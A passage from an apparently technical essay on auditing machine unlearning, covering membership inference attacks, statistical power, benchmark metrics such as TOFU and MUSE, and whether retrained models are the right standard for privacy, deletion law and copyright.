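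The audit's bound is also loose, because the audit assigns each model to the more likely distribution, which places the cut-off halfway between the two means when the spreads are equal. Two normal distributions with equal spreads and means two standard deviations apart satisfy ε = 10 at a δ of one in 100,000, and essentially no smaller ε. But the halfway cut-off has error rates of 16%, which give a bound of only 1.7 however many models the auditor tests. Output perturbation with a claimed ε of 10 had a measured bound of 2.5, and the choice of cut-off alone could explain a gap of that size.

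## When a test finds nothing

Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained a bound of zero for model clipping. This could mean that the method had removed nearly all of the forgotten data's influence, or that the audit was too weak to find what remained. The same ambiguity arises whenever a test finds no difference between unlearned and retrained models.

Which explanation is more plausible depends on the test's power, the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its unlearning method shifts the average loss on a patient's record. The hospital makes several unlearned and several retrained models, compares their average losses, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. As before, losses vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how often this comparison detects a true shift of 0.1 or 0.3.

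| Models of each kind | Power, shift of 0.1 | Power, shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 66% |
| 20 | 35% | 99.7% |
| 63 | 80% | over 99.9% |

A likelihood ratio can also measure how much evidence a pass provides. With five models of each kind, a perfect unlearning method passes 95% of the time and a method that shifts the loss by 0.1 passes 88% of the time. A pass is therefore only 1.08 times as likely under perfect unlearning, so it is almost no evidence that the method is perfect. With 63 models of each kind, the ratio is about 4.8. A report of "no significant difference" is hard to interpret unless it also gives the smallest difference the test would probably have found.

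### Trying the test on the original model

The most basic check is to run the attack on the original model, which was trained on the data. If the attack can't distinguish that model from a retrained one, we can't conclude anything about unlearning from its failure on the unlearned model. Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack nearly failed this check, since it hardly beat guessing on the original model.

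An attack can pass this check and still miss a bad deletion. It may detect the drop of 2 in loss that training caused but miss a drop of 0.2 that remains after unlearning. If it flags only unusually low losses, it will also miss an over-unlearned record. The hospital could therefore also test the attack on models that it has deliberately unlearned badly, some for half the usual number of steps and some for too many. If the attack detects both kinds but finds nothing in the finished model, the null result is stronger evidence that the deletion worked.

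Failing the check can also be good news, because the original model may have learned little specific from the record. To find out whether that is so, someone has to try a stronger attack.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on pre-trained language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the huge training dataset, the few passes through it, and the fuzzy boundary between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. They also found that small changes to a training text could make an attack classify it as unseen, even though a near-copy may reveal the same private information.

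Later work suggests the attacks were part of the problem. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, the browser company Brave's summary of its research, reports an attack designed for text generation with nearly twice the detection accuracy of earlier attacks.

### Four thousand pre-trained models

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) ran LiRA on pre-trained language models to find out how much a strong attack could detect. It was the largest such trial to date, with more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were similar to GPT-2 and were trained on text from C4, a collection of web pages.

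Each attack used 128 shadow models, each trained on a random half of the available texts. In the main experiment, models trained on their data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
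| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So the trace exists, but it is faint. These AUCs come from models that had not been made to forget anything, so they limit what an unlearning test could show. With an AUC of 0.699, about 33 supposedly forgotten texts and 33 unseen ones give an 80% chance of showing that the attack beats guessing (at the 5% level, if the texts vary independently). With an AUC of 0.547, the same chance requires about 590 of each. With fewer texts, a developer who had done nothing to make the model forget would often pass the test.

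Weaker versions of the attack found less. On the model with 140 million parameters, LiRA had an AUC of 0.594 with four shadow models and 0.678 with 64, while going from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. The score also mattered. The AUC was 0.678 with the loss but only 0.576 with logits, although the logit scale had worked better for Carlini and colleagues' image classifiers.

Repeating the training data made detection much easier. Hayes and colleagues trained one model with 44 million parameters once through the full dataset and another twice through half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. When they trained a model with 140 million parameters on only about 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for several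 epochs on a few thousand letters is closer to the 140-million-parameter experiment, so poor detection on pre-training data should not reassure its patients.

They also tested whether the model would reproduce the texts that LiRA detected. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 had been in the training data, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. The highest probability it assigned to the correct next 50 tokens was about 0.0067, and for most texts the probability was below 10⁻⁴³. They found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, but the experiment had little chance of finding one because hardly any of these texts could be extracted. It does show that a text's membership in the training data can be detectable even when the model can't recite the text, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't show that an unlearned record has become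 undetectable.

### Verdicts on single texts

An AUC describes an attack's performance over many texts, but a patient wants to know about one record. Hayes and colleagues measured how much the verdict on one text depends on chance. They trained 127 models with 302 million parameters on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the batches, and attacked all of them with the same set of shadow models. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the verdicts on individual texts varied a great deal.

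If LiRA flags a text on a share p of the models, two models chosen at random give different verdicts with probability

flip rate = 2 × p × (1 − p).

The flip rate is zero if the verdict never changes and 0.5 if it changes as often as a coin toss. At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. For 39.8% of training texts, the flip rate was at least 0.4, so the less common verdict came up on at least 28% of models. One likely reason verdicts change is that a text is easier to detect when the shuffle puts it near the end of training.

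A flag on such a text can still be good evidence, even though Hayes and colleagues rightly conclude that a correct verdict may be an accident of the seed. Only 0.03% of unseen texts had coin-toss verdicts, and the unseen texts were chosen at random. So most of the texts that LiRA flagged half the time when the model had trained on them would presumably have been flagged far less often if it had not. The instability weakens null results more. If the hospital's attack misses a record on one model, it might well have caught the same record on another model trained on the same data.

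Jebreel and colleagues found similar instability in image classifiers. They ran a full LiRA experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds, and each time listed the CIFAR-10 images that LiRA identified at an intended FPR of 0.001%. Two lists typically shared about half of their combined images. Of the 4,833 images on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) were on all 12.

Rankings were steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between two runs when Jebreel and colleagues ranked images by the gap between the likelihood ratios of models trained with and without each image. The top 2.24% of each ranking had 368 images common to all runs, as before, but only 2,280 appeared in at least one. Most images that dropped out of a top group had fallen just below its cut-off. A hospital that uses such scores to choose records for closer testing should therefore take a generous share of the ranking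 or combine several runs.

They also examined precision, the share of flagged examples that were in the training data. They set the threshold using shadow models, as an outsider would have to. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an intended FPR of 0.001%. The last two columns assume that 10% or 1% of the candidates were in the training data.

| Training of the classifier | Actual FPR | TPR | Precision, 10% | Precision, 1% |
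|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 0.002% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More protection against overfitting | 0.033% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, from a pre-trained model | 0.017% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

These are averages, and the actual FPR varied widely between models. As training improved, the classifiers became harder to attack and their accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. Much of the drop in LiRA's power therefore reflects the smaller trace that training data left in the original model. Researchers get a powerful test if they study unlearning on badly overfitted classifiers, but few people would want to deploy those models.

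The average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data is an easily computed warning sign. This ratio was 71 for the first classifier in the table, 1.9 for the second and 1.4 for the third. Across 41 configurations, LiRA succeeded more often when the ratio was higher. If the ratio for the hospital's original model is near 1, a test that finds nothing after unlearning would probably have found little beforehand. The ratio uses averages, though, so it can't rule out a few strongly memorised records.

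### Models too large to retrain

The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 48,000 times as much computation as training the largest models in the LiRA trial. LiRA would need dozens of retrained models, but frontier models, the most capable of their time, can cost so much to train that retraining even one is unaffordable.

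Developers could test small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but the results by size give them little basis for doing so. The AUC fell from 0.689 to 0.547 between 302 and 489 million parameters, then rose to 0.654 at 604 million, although Hayes and colleagues had expected it to stay roughly level. Training settings also matter. Two experiments with 140 million parameters and about 7 million texts gave AUCs of 0.678 and 0.573 after one epoch, probably because of different learning rates and chance variation. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset the same size for every model, detection became easier as models grew. Data per parameter therefore seems to matter as well as model size, and frontier developers don't all choose the same amount.

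Attacks that need no shadow models are practical to run on a frontier model, but they have often done no better than guessing. If such an attack finds a trace, and the comparison between forgotten and unseen texts is fair, that is evidence against the developer. If it finds none, the deletion may have worked or the attack may be too weak.

Testing is easier for data that entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can keep the pre-trained model fixed and repeat only the fine-tuning with and without the record. A hospital could do this with its patient letters. For pre-training data, a developer could prepare for later audits by adding a random half of a pool of canaries to the training data, as in U-LiRA+. Comparing the two halves on the original model would show how much the attack can detect, and comparing them again after unlearning would show how much it can still detect. This requires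 no retraining, but it measures the attack's power only on the planted texts, and an ordinary web page that someone asks to have removed may leave a much fainter trace.

### TOFU's forget quality

To save compute, benchmarks for language models usually compare an unlearned model with a single retrained one instead of using shadow models. TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, does this with a set of questions. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, which is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a reworded correct answer. Each probability is first adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that retains the correct answer has a low truth ratio.

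TOFU then compares the truth ratios of the two models using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(r) be the share of questions on which a model's truth ratio is at most r. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two models' curves,

D = max over r of |F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r)|.

For n questions, let λ = D × √(n/2). The forget quality is the p-value, approximately

p ≈ 2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …).

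This is the chance of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. A higher score counts as better forgetting, and researchers commonly treat anything above 0.05 as a pass.

The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. TOFU has 20 questions per author, and its standard forget sets contain 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

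| Forget set | Questions | Forget quality if D = 0.15 | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.02 | 0.135 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

A gap of 0.15 looks like nearly perfect forgetting with 40 questions and like a clear failure with 400. Methods that seem to do worse on the larger forget set may leave no larger a gap there than on the smaller one. Reporting the gap, D, with a confidence interval would make the results comparable.

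Even the p-value is less reliable than it looks. The formula treats questions as independent, but the 40 questions in the smallest forget set concern only two authors. The test also uses only one retrained model, so it does not account for variation among retrained models.

The comparison also ignores which question each truth ratio belongs to. Suppose a retrained model has a truth ratio of 0.4 on one question and 0.9 on another, and the unlearned model has 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The two sets of numbers are identical, so D is zero and the forget quality is 1. A per-example attack would detect the difference on both questions.

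### MUSE's PrivLeak

MUSE uses a membership inference attack instead. The attack, called Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens in a text. It assumes that an unseen text is likely to contain some very improbable tokens. MUSE uses AUC to measure how well this score separates the forget set from unseen texts. Its PrivLeak score is the unlearned model's AUC minus the retrained model's, divided by the retrained model's. Wei and colleagues used the same leakage formula for their emails.

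Subtracting the retrained model's AUC only partly corrects for the difference between the two groups of texts. PrivLeak is 0.10 whether AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.55 or from 0.70 to 0.77. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the first rise corresponds to a shift of 0.18 standard deviations and the second to 0.30, so the same PrivLeak can result from traces of quite different sizes.

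A weak attack also pulls the score towards zero. On Wei and colleagues' random emails, the loss attack measured a leakage of 0.190 for GPT-2 before unlearning, but only 0.060 for Llama 2. A leakage of 0.05 after unlearning would therefore be a large drop for GPT-2 and a very small one for Llama 2. The original model's score should appear beside every PrivLeak result, so readers can see how much leakage there was to remove.

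PrivLeak is also an average-case score, so under-unlearning on some texts and over-unlearning on others can cancel out.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

When an evaluation uses only one attack, the choice of attack can change which unlearning method ranks higher, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues found for SalUn and SFRon. Their other experiments on image classifiers help explain this, because the best attack depended on how the developer had trained the model.

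For classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, an attack based on a version of the prediction's entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was 82% accurate, compared with 81% for the quantile attack. When the classifier started from a pre-trained model, the entropy attack's accuracy fell to 58%, while the quantile attack still reached 73%. An auditor who had chosen the entropy attack for its results on the first kind of classifier would have greatly underestimated the trace that training data left in the second.

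The ranking of attacks also changes with the measure of success. On their standard CIFAR-100 classifier, the quantile attack was more accurate than LiRA, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was only 0.24%, compared with 2.5% for LiRA. (They used five shadow models where an attack needed them, far fewer than LiRA needs to work well, so this comparison may be unfair to LiRA.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* that a common attack can fail to detect large differences between unlearning methods. They removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran an attack based on the model's confidence. Its success rate was about 0.30 on the retrained model and on models unlearned by three methods, so all three methods appeared to have worked.

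Their own test is applied to a group of images rather than to each image separately. Training on the images adjusts the same weights for all of them, which should make the model's outputs on them statistically dependent. The test splits the group into random halves, measures the dependence between the outputs on the two halves, and compares the result with those for a group known to be in the training data and a group known not to be. The table shows how often the test classified groups of 1,000 forgotten images as unseen, along with the model's accuracy on the forgotten images.

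| Method | Attack success rate | Groups classified as unseen | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.30 | 87% | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 0.29 | 84% | 98.6% |
| SalUn | 0.29 | 52% | 98.5% |
| Unroll | 0.30 | 3% | 99.2% |

The dependence test showed that Unroll had left nearly every group looking like training data, which the confidence attack had missed completely. But the dependence test may also have missed a trace that counting correct answers reveals. Training with random labels did almost as well on the test as retraining, yet the resulting model still classified 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model. That difference is far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

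The dependence test also needs large groups, so it couldn't be used for a single patient's record. With one common type of network, its F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases found) on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, rose from 0.63 with 400 images to 0.85 with 2,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not distinguish unlearning from a general decline in the model.

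If one attack finds a trace of the data and another doesn't, the positive result counts for more, provided that attack's false positive rate is right, because the null result doesn't refute it. But an auditor who tries enough attacks will eventually find a trace by chance, so they should name the attacks in advance or correct for the number tried, as they would for the number of cut-offs.

### Changing the questions

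A benchmark's fixed list of questions can also miss information that slightly different questions would bring out. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks. Some changes made supposedly forgotten information accessible again, while others revealed that the model had lost much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than the original benchmark had suggested. The benchmarks were especially vulnerable to changes that loosely connected the forget set with the retain set. For instance, a modified question might ask about a patient from each set together, where the original benchmark asks about only one patient at a time.

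Thaker and colleagues also warn that developers can fit a method to the test questions when a benchmark is unclear about exactly what the model should forget. A good score then shows that the model handles those questions, but not that it has forgotten the data.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that tests can also wrongly indicate that a model has kept knowledge it lost. Some evaluations train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns, and this training can itself teach the model that information. They also found that results varied considerably between tasks and that many evaluations relied on spurious correlations. They recommend that tests add as little new information as possible and take into account the task people will use the model for.

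Suppose a tester fine-tunes the hospital's unlearned model on 20 letters about a rare disease, and the model then names that disease as the one a deleted patient had. The fine-tuning may have recovered information from the patient's record, or the model may be repeating what was in the 20 letters. Fine-tuning a retrained model on the same letters would help to show which. If the retrained model names the disease just as often, the unlearned model's answer is no evidence that it had kept anything from the patient's record.

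## Whether a retrained model is the right standard

All of these tests use retrained models as their reference, even where nobody can afford to train one. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Retraining without the forget set defines one clear target.
2. A model that differs from retrained models has not forgotten the data.
3. A model that matches retrained models has forgotten the data.
4. Forgetting in this sense is what people want.

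Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Models trained in stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then specialised material. Yu, He and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages prevents local unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, from reaching a single target. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization are both local methods.

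Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One developer trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains in the reverse order. Each stage fits its own dataset, while a penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two developers end up with different weights. Both then run gradient ascent on the same forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

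Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and X holds the k inputs in the forget set. The correct answers in the forget set don't appear in the formula because they push both models equally. In directions that the inputs don't touch, the difference stays as it was. In all other directions it grows exponentially.

Suppose the two models differ by 0.2 in one such direction, and each step multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 20 steps they differ by about 1.35. At least one of them must be 0.67 or more away from the retrained model, wherever that model lies.

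The theorem assumes that the inputs come from continuous distributions and that those in the forget set are linearly independent. It doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletions during training, or come with a certificate. Its exponential growth also comes largely from gradient ascent, because squared error has no upper limit. With enough steps, even a single model will usually move arbitrarily far from any target. The practical question is whether training order matters within the few steps a developer would take.

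Yu and colleagues tested this on five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in sequence: instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then ran gradient ascent with the refusals as the forget set. The table shows how this changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

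| Position of the refusals | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.121 | +0.059 |
| Second | +0.193 | −0.075 |
| Third | +0.187 | −0.225 |
| Last | +0.362 | +0.007 |

For both models, the best and worst orders are more than 20% apart. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, the model also forgot most slowly when the refusals came last, immediately before unlearning. A number of steps that is enough for an old patient record may therefore be too few for a recent one.

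Each order had only one fine-tuned model, so variation between training runs may explain some of the spread in mathematics scores. It is less likely to explain such a regular pattern in the speed of forgetting. Two of the Llama models also had almost identical starting points but diverged during unlearning.

Yu and colleagues tested how far forgetting spreads in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 requests, in all six possible orders. They then had the model unlearn one of the two unsafe wordings. The other wording also became improbable in two of the six orders.

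None of these experiments includes a retrained model. That wouldn't matter if all the versions had the same target, but under a careful definition their targets differ. (ε,δ)-unlearning holds the training procedure fixed, including the order of its stages. A model that learned A before B should therefore match a model retrained on what remains of A and then on what remains of B. Two unlearned models can differ even if both match their targets. On this reading, the result counts more against methods that ignore a model's history than against retraining as a standard.

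The objection is stronger when the model's training history is unknown. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave that model as it is and repeat only its own training stages, but a clinic that buys the finished model cannot tell which retrained model to compare it with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable. It proposes a condition of statistical independence that a tester can check without a retrained model, and proves that this condition, combined with a limit on how much usefulness the model loses, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

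### Honest retraining that fails the test

If the standard is a fixed training procedure, someone has to decide how much of the procedure to fix. Ribero and colleagues show what can go wrong. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used several simple methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. They also retrained models from scratch without those images, but changed the procedure, using a different batch size for some models and half as many training steps for others.

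They then compared each group with models retrained in the standard way. The first two result columns show how often a test found a difference larger than ε allows, with δ set to zero. The last column gives results for their proposed relative test.

| Method | Rejected at ε = 0 | Rejected at ε = 0.1 | Rejected by relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
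| SSD (shrinking weights tied to the forget set) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, other batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

At ε = 0, the test rejected every model, including both kinds retrained without the images. With a small tolerance, ε = 0.1, it always rejected the models retrained with half the steps and never rejected those unlearned with random labels, so an approximate method looked better than retraining without the images.

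The test correctly detected that the distributions differ, since training for half as long produces a different kind of model, but it would be a mistake to treat that difference as a trace of the ten images. A tester can avoid this mistake by retraining with the developer's batch size and number of training steps. Approximate methods need a further control because they involve extra steps that retraining doesn't have. The tester can use the control from Pandey and colleagues, which is to run the unlearning procedure on a retrained model with nothing to delete.

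Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better null hypothesis might be that the unlearned model has the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set by some procedure or other. They consider a practical test of this an open problem, so they fall back on the relative test, whose null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original),

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two distributions that a tester can estimate from samples. The relative test passed both kinds of honest retraining every time. It also passed random labels and rejected the other three methods, although Ribero and colleagues caution that their versions of the methods were too simple for a ranking.

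This remedy can pass models that are still easy to recognise, as in the earlier example with a mean loss of 2.2. It can also miss over-unlearning. Suppose the mean loss on a record is 1.1 for original models, 3.0 for retrained models and 9 for unlearned ones. The unlearned models pass because they are 6 away from the retrained models and 7.9 away from the originals, even though a loss of 9 reveals that the record was deleted. Where the original and retrained models hardly differ, as on a standard consent form, minor side effects of the unlearning method determine whether the models pass.

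A better way to separate harmless differences from harmful ones is by whether they depend on which data was deleted. If unlearning raises the loss on every patient letter by 0.3, an adversary can tell only that the hospital used an unlearning method. A rise on one patient's letter alone also shows whose record the hospital removed. To isolate differences that depend on the deleted record, the tester can compare models that unlearned it with models that never trained on it and unlearned someone else's, as Hayes and colleagues did with images. The tester still has to check separately for damage that affects all records equally.

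### A match on some inputs only

A tester can compare models on only so many inputs, and a match on those may not extend to others. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied slightly altered copies of forgotten images. They define the residual knowledge about an image as

r = P(unlearned model labels a copy correctly) / P(retrained model labels a copy correctly),

where each copy has a small random change. If the unlearned model recognises 60 copies out of 100 and the retrained model 40, then r is 1.5.

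In one experiment, researchers removed half the images of one class from a small set of photographs. One unlearning method, which uses a linear approximation of the network, came within 1.4 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy on retained, forgotten and new images. Yet the unlearned model's residual knowledge stayed above 1. A membership inference attack, another common test, also detected a trace that the accuracy scores had missed. It failed 16% of the time on the unlearned model and 27% on the retrained one. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge after a barely visible change to the image.

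Hsu and colleagues give an example of the possible harm. Someone withdraws from a face-recognition payment system, but the system still accepts a slightly altered picture of their face, which an impostor could use.

These figures lack a baseline comparing two separately retrained models. The ratio for retraining is 1 by definition, because it compares the retrained model with itself. Two separately retrained models would also disagree on some copies, and averaging the ratios would push the result above 1. If one model recognises 50 copies of an image and the other recognises 100, the ratio is 0.5 or 2, depending on which count is the numerator, and the average of the two is 1.25. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of a trace unless pairs of retrained models usually score lower.

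Hsu and colleagues also prove that unlearned and retrained models will inevitably disagree somewhere near a given input, even if the method satisfies (ε,δ)-unlearning. But "inevitably" here means with a probability of at least about

2δ / (1 − e^(−ε))

when the input has many dimensions. For ε = 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, that is about three in 100,000. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. So the theorem does little to weaken a strong guarantee. By the post-processing property, trying altered copies is one more test on the model, and ε and δ limit it as they limit every other test. The experiments are a problem for developers who have no such guarantee and rely on a few matching scores.

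They leave the extension to text as an open problem. The hospital could do something similar by comparing losses on paraphrases of the patient's record as well as on the record itself.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even if an unlearned model had exactly the same weights as a retrained one, the weights would not show which data produced them. They compare a model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

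Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples, and a different batch can have almost the same average. A developer who has kept a log of the training run can look up every step that used the patient's record and replace the logged batch with a substitute that omits it. The log then describes a run that never used the record, although the weights are unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An auditor who recomputes the steps has to allow for small rounding differences between computers, and a good forgery stays within that allowance.

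Large batches make forging easier. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples lies within a distance s of the overall mean with a probability of at least

1 − σ² / (b × s²).

Two batches that are both within s of the mean are within 2s of each other. With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the probability that one batch is within s of the mean is at least 90%. The developer can search through many substitutes, so the guaranteed chance of forging a single step is also about 90%. For a run of 1,000 steps, the proof multiplies these probabilities, so the guaranteed chance of forging the whole run is almost zero. The guarantee is useful for a run of that length only if the batches are enormous.

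Forging a step may be much easier than the proof suggests. Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in batches of 1,000 images. To forge a step that had used the image to be deleted, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one that gave the closest weights. These were typically about one millionth away from the true weights. When they could draw on only 1,000 other images, the error was still below one in 10,000. However, they forged separate steps, not a complete run. Close substitutes should also be easy to find when the deleted image is only one of 1,000 in the batch.

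This objection is strong against any definition that counts a model as unlearned if its weights could have come from the retain set, but much weaker against a definition based on distributions. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, but ten heads are still evidence that the coin is biased. Likewise, a retrained model could have a loss of 1.1 on the patient's record if someone chose its batches for that purpose. But if models retrained with random batches have a mean loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss of 1.1 is more than nine standard deviations below the mean. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable an outcome is under each hypothesis, so it can be overwhelming even when the outcome is possible under both.

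Thudi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that a developer who can choose how to sample the batches could make the two distributions identical, so the standard has to fix the sampling rule in advance. The broad null hypothesis that Ribero and colleagues would like to test needs a similar restriction, because it may include the original model if it allows every way of choosing batches.

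The advice on auditing from Thudi and colleagues still holds. Neither the final weights nor a log of the run can prove that a developer left the record out. A certificate covers only an algorithm, so someone still has to check that the developer ran it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets a developer prove that a computer ran a given program on given data.

How much this matters depends on what the patient is worried about. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, an adversary who sees the model can't learn from it whether the patient's record was in the training data. But if she objects to the hospital having used her record at all, the model's behaviour can't show whether it did.

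### Removing data and removing knowledge

A perfectly retrained model may still disappoint the person who asked for the deletion. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing training data from suppressing certain outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. Suppose the hospital retrains without a patient's record. If a user put her age and address in a prompt, the model could infer her illness from what it learned about similar patients. It could even produce her telephone number, since it was trained on many other numbers.

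Retraining also leaves open what belongs in the forget set. If someone asks a company to delete pictures of her, Bogen and colleagues ask, should it remove only those that show her alone, or also family photographs and those where she is in the background? The hospital has the same problem with a letter in which the patient's sister mentions the illness. A model retrained with that letter may contain information about the illness that a model retrained without it lacks, so two correctly retrained models can set different standards.

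Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, call the two aims data-level and knowledge-level unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then made the model unlearn one novel published after its general training. They scored sentences from that novel's fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, the attack that MUSE uses. Sentences further from those in the novel, as measured by the model's internal representations, tended to look less forgotten.

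They searched for such gaps in other cases by generating sentences related to a forget set. They trained a copy of the model further on the forget set and looked for fluent sentences that this training made more probable, but whose internal representations were far from those of the forget set. They compared 100 of these sentences with the forget set on seven common scores, using three language models and two unlearning methods. In the table, a gap means that the average scores differ by more than half a standard deviation.

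| Forget set | Comparisons with a gap | Of these, generated sentences looked less forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 |
| Toxic comments | 17 of 42 | 15 |
| Texts related to biological weapons | 22 of 42 | 15 |

Overall, 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%) showed a gap. This is good evidence that a score on the forget set can be a poor guide to related material. It doesn't show how often typical related sentences escape unlearning, because Jia and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme cases. They also made no comparison with retrained models. In the fan-fiction experiment, a model retrained without the novel would still have trained on the fan fiction, so it could have learned the characters and the plot from that. This is correct behaviour by the standard of retraining, but someone who wants the story gone would consider it a failure.

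### What deletion laws ask for

Whether a retrained model is the right standard depends on the purpose, and the standard fits privacy best. According to Bogen and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often take the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation to cover trained models as well as the data, but how it applies to models is still disputed. California's privacy law gives companies 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90, which is little time to retrain a large model. Regulators may also demand the deletion of a whole model, not just particular records.

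Some privacy rules concern what people can see or infer, which retraining doesn't control. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to remove certain results from the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily delete the underlying information. California's privacy regulators treat what a company infers about someone as personal information if the company uses it to build a profile of that person. None of these rules limits ε or requires a statistical comparison with retrained models.

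If a patient objects that the hospital used her record without consent, retraining the model without it resolves her complaint. The model may still infer something about her from other patients' records, but Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if those patients consented. If she instead wants the model to stop revealing her illness, the hospital needs to suppress that output, whatever its source. This can conflict with deleting her data, because a filter may have to store the information it blocks. A likelihood-ratio test against retrained models helps check whether the hospital has resolved the first complaint, but it provides little evidence about the second.

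### Copyright

Under copyright law, courts decide case by case whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and no formula captures that judgment. Removing the work from the training data doesn't guarantee that the outputs will be different enough. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, even though its training data contained no unlicensed copies of the character. The data did include personal photographs, for instance from Disney World.

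Removal can also go too far. A model without the work can't use it for parody or other lawful purposes. A developer might have to remove other cartoon mice to make the character unrecognisable.

Retrained models could also be used in court as evidence of what caused an output. For example, an artist might claim that a model copied her picture. The developer retrains without the picture, gets a similar output, and argues that the original model would have produced it anyway. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies of the picture, or works derived from it, may remain in the data. If the retrained model's output is different, the artist could cite the difference as evidence for her claim. They are wary of this argument too, because two models trained on the same data can also produce different outputs.

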